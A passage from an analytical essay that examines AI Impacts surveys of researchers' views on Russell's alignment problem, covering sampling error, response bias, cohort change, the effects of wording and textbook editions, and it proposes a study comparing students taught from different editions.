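| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In the 2016 column, 70% of AI researchers called the problem at least moderately important after reading the argument, and only 11% said it wasn't real. But 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems. This seems to reflect their priorities more than an inability to see the problem, though recognising a problem in a printed argument is much easier than noticing it unprompted.

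AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 it wrote in its *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", so the latest answers reported here are three years old.

### Whether chance could explain the rise

AI Impacts reports that 1,322 people answered Russell's question in 2023 but gives no count for the earlier years. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the totals in the table are higher than the number who answered this one. A similar question, on the priority of safety research, had 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022.

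If Russell's question had about as many answers, the standard error of the difference between 39% and 58% is about 5 points. The 19-point rise is almost four times that, far more than chance would normally produce. Even with only 80 answers in each year, the rise would be about two and a half times the standard error.

The share of researchers who considered the problem at least very important fell from 58% in 2022 to 54% in 2023. That drop is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3 points, so it may be due to chance. The share who put the problem at the top of the field fell from 21% to 13%, a drop of about three standard errors, which is less likely to be due to chance.

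### Who answers

About five out of six researchers contacted in 2022 and 2023 did not reply. If those who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the percentages would be too high.

Selection bias could also produce a false rise, but it would have to be strong. Suppose 39% of researchers held this view in both 2016 and 2022, and everyone was equally likely to respond in 2016. For the 2022 figure to reach 58%, researchers who held the view would have to be more than twice as likely to respond as the others, with response rates of roughly 25% and 12%.

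AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts notes that a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

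AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy both have a stake in the debate. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey and also funds much of the teaching on AI safety. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any one funder because money for such work has been easy to find. Critics can check the results against the published questions and data.

The sample underrepresents industry, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in teaching. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents to the 2023 survey as among non-respondents. The survey also didn't invite engineers who never publish, though most computing students are more likely to become engineers than to write papers for NeurIPS.

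### New people or changed minds

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 authors from the two conferences. The roughly 4,271 people contacted in 2022 came from a random half of the authors at the same conferences, so the number of authors had grown about fivefold. Most people in the 2022 sample can't have been in the 2016 sample.

The share of researchers calling the problem at least very important could therefore have risen from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022 without anyone changing their mind. If a fifth of the 2022 respondents had been in the field in 2016 and still answered as researchers did then, about 63% of the newcomers would have to rate the problem that highly for the total to reach 58%.

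Researchers have to ask the same people twice to separate the two explanations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey that recontacted people from the 2016 survey but reworded many questions. In 2022, AI Impacts recontacted everyone who had completed either survey and asked them the questions they had seen before. Its main report on the 2022 survey doesn't compare their earlier and later answers. That comparison would help, because a researcher who called the problem unimportant in 2016 and very important in 2022 must have learned something after university.

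### ChatGPT came too late

Public events, rather than teaching, could be the explanation. By October 2023, researchers had seen the launch of ChatGPT, two famous open letters on AI risk and the first serious moves towards regulation. These events, or the technical progress behind them, probably changed some opinions. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date had moved to 2047.

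The big rise in concern about Russell's alignment problem had already happened by the time the 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. Afterwards, the share of researchers who called the problem at least very important stayed about the same, even though researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner.

The fourth edition also came out too late for many respondents to have learned from it as students. It was published in 2020, and the people surveyed in 2022 had published at a leading conference in 2021. Few can have gone from a first AI course to a paper at such a conference in about a year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of the 2023 survey that the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so at least half had started by about 2018. Some established researchers may have read the new chapter because they teach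 from the book, though textbook authors usually have students in mind.

The third edition is a slightly more plausible explanation, since more respondents in 2022 than in 2016 could have learned from its pages on human extinction. But AI systems also became much more capable between the two surveys.

AI Impacts breaks down one related answer by experience. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The figure was 55% among those who had started their PhD by 2003 and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their current field. The gap might be larger if newer teaching had made a great difference. But the comparison is between different people at different career stages, the groups overlap, and the most experienced group may be small.

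### How much depends on the wording

The surveys are comparable because they use the same wording each time, but that wording isn't neutral. The passage names Russell, a famous researcher, and presents his argument without a counterargument. Three of the five possible answers begin with "Yes". The passage also combines two claims, so respondents can't indicate that they accept that objectives can be wrong but doubt that machines will seek resources. The preprint called this item "the alignment problem". The journal version calls it Russell's description of "a key concern", which is more accurate.

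Another pair of questions shows how much wording can affect answers. In both 2022 and 2023, one group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's *inability to control* AI would do so, although the second outcome is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely.

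Researchers also seem less worried about alignment when they rate it alongside other risks. In 2023, 1,345 people rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, and 86% thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Ranked by the share who chose "extreme", biased systems that worsen injustice came sixth, and the alignment scenario, a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals, came seventh.

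Other surveys give a mixed picture. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 language-processing researchers, in which 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". Someone can hold both views and still think alignment is important, but many of those who teach computer science expect things to turn out well.

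### Agreeing with an idea and knowing it

AI Impacts explains Russell's argument before asking about it, so its results can't show how many researchers already knew the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts which safety concepts they had heard of. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. That prediction is essentially the second premise in Russell's passage.

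Yet 78% of the same experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many apparently accept this conclusion without knowing the terms used by those who argue for it. Some may know the idea of instrumental convergence but not the term, since the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook illustrates it with Minsky's theorem-proving program.

Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts, and concluded that communication about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts clearly. That may be good advice, but this result doesn't establish it, because learning the concepts could make people worry, or people who were already worried could be more likely to learn them. The same problem applies to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median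 extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Only a randomised experiment could separate the two explanations.

Field sorts the experts' views into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. A course built around rational agents might make the second view seem more natural. But the survey did not record what everyone studied, and with only 111 people it could have detected only a large effect.

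### Education in the existing surveys

The main information AI Impacts reports about respondents' education is the region where they did their undergraduate degree. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. They also gave a higher median risk of extinction, 10% compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Regions differ in much besides curriculum, including language, news and local industry, so these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of courses.

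Padiyath and colleagues' survey comes closer because it asked about ethics courses, but it didn't ask about alignment. Some newer expert surveys are further from the question. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chances of events such as large losses from cybercrime or a government restricting a model's release. Such forecasts may be more useful for making government policy than for revising a syllabus.

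### A comparison between editions

Comparing students before and after their departments switched to the fourth edition would work better with a few precautions:

1. Use old syllabi to find universities that switched from Russell and Norvig's third edition to the fourth, and the term in which each one did.
2. Find similar universities whose AI courses kept the same edition over the same years.
3. Invite everyone who took the course in the two years before and after the switch, whether or not they remember reading the book.
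4. Start with the clinic's scheduler, and have markers who don't know the edition check whether each answer questions the objective.
5. Only then show Russell's passage, because it gives the answer away. Finish by asking where people first heard of the alignment problem.

Suppose the share of students who question the objective rises from 40% of earlier students to 55% of later ones at the universities that switched to the new edition. At the other universities, it rises from 40% to 50%, perhaps because of news about chatbots. The new edition then accounts for about 5 points of the 15-point rise.

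Detecting an effect that small would take a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting even a 10-point effect, the team would need roughly 780 answers in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total. At the 15% response rate AI Impacts got in 2023, that means sending around 21,000 invitations. A 5-point effect would require four times as many. Students in the same class share a lecturer, which makes their answers less independent, so the team would need an even larger sample.

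The team also needs to check whether the comparison universities changed editions, because Poole and Mackworth's book changed too, and a course that moved between its editions would not be a fair control. Lecturers may also rewrite their own slides when a new edition arrives, so the team should collect the slides and should probably describe any result as the effect of switching rather than of chapter 1.

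AI Impacts could get a rougher answer with little extra work by adding two questions to its next survey: what year respondents took their first AI course, and what main textbook it used. Comparing people who started in the same year with different textbooks would remove some of the effect of age and news. But the survey would include only people who went on to publish research, and many of them may not remember which edition they used.
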